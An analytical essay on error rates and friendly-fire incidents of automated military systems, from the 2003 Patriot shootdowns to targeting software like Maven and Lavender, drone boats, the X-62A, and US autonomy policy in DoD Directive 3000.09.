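The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of how Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003. Two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported one of them to a command centre as an Iraqi missile. The centre labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and identified itself as the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a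 missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. The officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. If Hawley is right, the new guardrail contributed to the accident, because under it an order to prepare the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire.

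There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. The second battery's report was therefore poor confirmation of the first, since the same interference could have caused both. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

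An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. In December 2004, Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so a more senior officer may have rejected the board's recommendation.

Hawley mainly blames the Army for teaching crews to trust Patriot without question, training them in rote drills and giving them too little practice at supervising an automatic system. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a technical specialist from the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

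### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published some of the few available figures on how many friendly flights a weapon of this kind was exposed to. The full report is classified, but according to its summary, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights among some 60 Patriot units during 30 days of war. The units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

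The two shootdowns give very different rates, depending on the exposure.

| Exposure | Amount | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sightings, if every unit had tracked every flight once | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The rate per flight matters most to a pilot. A commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire should look at the first row. (Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. The third was a US F-16 that destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to the jet, so no Patriot fired.)

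The rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If $f$ is the chance that Patriot engages a friendly aircraft on any one flight, and it engages all nine missiles, the expected share of engagements against friendly aircraft is roughly

$$\frac{41{,}000f}{41{,}000f+9}$$

A system can be right about almost every aircraft it sees and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its engagements. Patriot's rate of one mistaken engagement in 20,500 flights meant that 18% of its engagements were wrong. To reduce that share to 1%, it would have needed a rate of no more than one in about 450,000 flights.

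Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if every flight carried the same independent risk, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but found that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the mismatch to Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed for different conditions. Safeguard was meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to confuse with missiles and commanders would accept great risks.

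The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that operators need to question the system, but warns that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within a minute. After 2003 the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and trained crews on incidents like the two shootdowns. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

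### Whether good organisations can prevent such accidents

According to Perrow's theory of normal accidents, complex, tightly coupled systems will fail in unforeseen ways, and no organisation can fully meet the conflicting demands of running them. It needs central control to respond to failures that spread quickly, but it also needs people on the spot who know the system and are free to improvise when a failure is hard to understand.

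High-reliability theory holds that some organisations can run complex, dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. Its usual examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where a small mistake could kill many people. These organisations defer to experienced people, learn from failures and stay wary after long periods without trouble. They can also move authority up or down the hierarchy as a situation requires. On this theory, the Army could have prevented the Patriot shootdowns with better crews and a culture less trusting of the system's automation.

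Hawley accepts parts of both theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, in Perrow's sense that failures were inevitable given the system's characteristics. But he criticises Patriot units for falling short of high-reliability organisations, partly because the Army moves operators to other jobs before they become proficient. These views are compatible if good organisations make accidents rarer without eliminating them. Hawley says specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of error will occur, but not how many or when. Such predictions help designers decide what to fix, but don't tell them how often errors will still occur afterwards.

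Neither theory fully explains the Tornado shootdown. Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, so the interaction was foreseeable. A more experienced crew might have hesitated, but it would still have had only a minute to decide, no IFF reply and a poor view of the airspace. Patriot crews also rarely get practice in real engagements, whereas carrier deck crews routinely launch and recover aircraft.

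### Ding's explanation: software that users see too late

Ding proposes a third explanation, which he calls software development lifecycle theory. American defence contractors have typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software. Users have little say until the final tests, when major changes are slow and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to confusing displays, hazards that nobody discovers because developers don't know how the system will be used, and hazards that testers discover too late to fix.

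A Patriot failure in 1991 shows how a known fault can survive. An Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored the number 0.1 with a tiny error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the clock error was

$$3{,}600{,}000\times0.000000095\approx0.34\text{ seconds}$$

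A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. Ding writes that specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Soldiers in the field knew that it was being run for that long.

Ding tests the theory on four cases. The first is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for adding a rate-of-change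 indicator. The Navy's 153-page investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company.

After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the system's poor identification friend or foe (IFF) performance, which was familiar from training exercises. Ding explains this by saying that the contractor built components to meet technical requirements and left operators to cope with the remaining problems.

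The third case involves simpler automation. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's touch-screen controls let crew at different stations take over the steering and the propellers, and the crew lost track of who controlled what. When the Navy asked its sailors afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

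Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from its development unit, Kessel Run, which works in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. The software performed poorly when it had to handle far more flights than it was built for, but the team repaired it within 12 hours.

The theory best explains why armed forces keep using systems with known faults. It explains the F/A-18 case less well, and Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit normal accident theory. His four cases can't show how much the waterfall process raises the risk of an accident. Three are accidents he already knew about, and he has no comparison group of waterfall systems that worked safely. The fourth, Kabul, was a single 17-day operation in which a software failure would probably have diverted a plane rather than caused one to be shot down.

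Working in short cycles may also prevent a weapon from building up a long test record for any one version, if it changes every few weeks. Ding himself doubts that continuous delivery suits systems such as nuclear command and control.

### Drone boats and an AI-flown fighter

In August 2025, Reuters reported two mishaps in US Navy tests of drone boats. During one test off California, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another struck it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A source told Reuters that both mishaps resulted from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another company.

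The Wall Street Journal described a Navy exercise in May 2025 in which more than a dozen drone boats rejected commands and automatically stopped as a fail-safe, which left them drifting as obstacles to other vessels. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem when they stopped at dark traffic signals in San Francisco.

The X-62A has a much better public record. It is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it, and the US defence research agency DARPA used it to test AI pilots trained partly by reinforcement learning. DARPA announced in 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights.

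The 21 flights are strong evidence that AI can fly a fighter in close combat without immediately endangering its crew, but weak evidence about rare failures. Even if none of them had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights. The flights also did not all test the same software, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the testing. DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights.

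Comparing the two programmes is misleading without knowing how many hours the drone boats ran without trouble. Leaks tend to expose failures and official announcements tend to present successes, so the public sees an unrepresentative sample of both. The safeguards also differed, since the X-62A had trained pilots on board who could take over at once, while the drone boats had nobody aboard who could stop them.

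### Published error rates for targeting software

Few error rates have been published for software that recognises or recommends targets, and most come from officials or anonymous sources. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles in images. It performed well on images taken at an angle, but was right only about 25% of the time on images from another sensor pointed almost straight down. The program still reported about 90% confidence, so a human supervisor who relied on that figure would have had no warning of the distribution shift.

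Maven is a US military system that picks out possible targets in images and other data. According to figures Bloomberg published in 2024, its algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. The algorithms' accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The figures don't include how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, which matters more for civilians nearby.

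In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers on Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time. If those cases were representative, roughly 3,700 people were marked wrongly. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each case before authorising a strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

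The Lavender figure depends on what counted as a correct answer. Deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group takes more judgement than identifying a tank. If officers widened the definition of membership, more of the program's suggestions would count as correct even if the program had not improved.

None of the three figures is a rate of wrongful attacks. Estimating that rate would require the number of recommendations, the share that were wrong, the share of those that people approved, and the share of approved targets that forces attacked. People may catch some errors, but experiments on automation bias suggest they will miss many when a machine has already given an answer. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and people caught half the errors, they would approve 50 wrong recommendations. If they caught a tenth, they would approve 90.

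The human check may soon weaken further. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers a revised US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon says that its AI does not currently select or strike targets by itself and that humans remain in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine has not been made public.

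### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait operates Patriot batteries, so the incident could easily be mistaken for a repeat of 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the Iraq war.

Early American statements blamed Kuwaiti air defences without specifying whether the missiles came from the ground or an aircraft. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering the country. By then, ground-based weapons were no longer the main explanation, but officials had not publicly confirmed the new one. In December, Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) still attributed the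 losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

Nobody can count these losses as failures of an automated weapon until investigators publish what fired and why. Both facts matter because a faulty identification system could have contributed even if a pilot fired, and a Patriot crew could have overruled a correct classification.

People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no Patriot system is involved. According to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026.

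### What US policy requires in testing

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the main American rules. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before fielding a weapon, developers must verify its hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

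The directive requires further testing when a weapon already in service is changed, including checks that a software update has not damaged its safety features. But it sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so a weapon could pass after either 20 or 2,000 successful tests.

The directive generally requires senior officials to approve weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, before development and again before use. It exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, though these must still be tested. Patriot's automatic mode fits this exemption, even though Patriot has the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft.

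Software that only recommends targets may also escape that review, because a person makes the final choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover more of the serious errors, since a wrong recommendation can lead to a death even when a person approves it.

The requirement for human judgement is hard to test. Air-defence systems have long operated under a similar rule of "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials thought the rule required little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". A useful test would measure how often a trained crew stops a wrong engagement in the time available.

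These rules may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

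The Pentagon is also changing how it buys autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, a programme that brings companies together with military units and will expand or cancel systems based on their results in competitions, exercises and combat. Ding recommends this kind of early contact with users. But competitions reward weapons that perform well in a few trials, and a fault that occurs once in 20,000 flights would almost certainly not appear in them.
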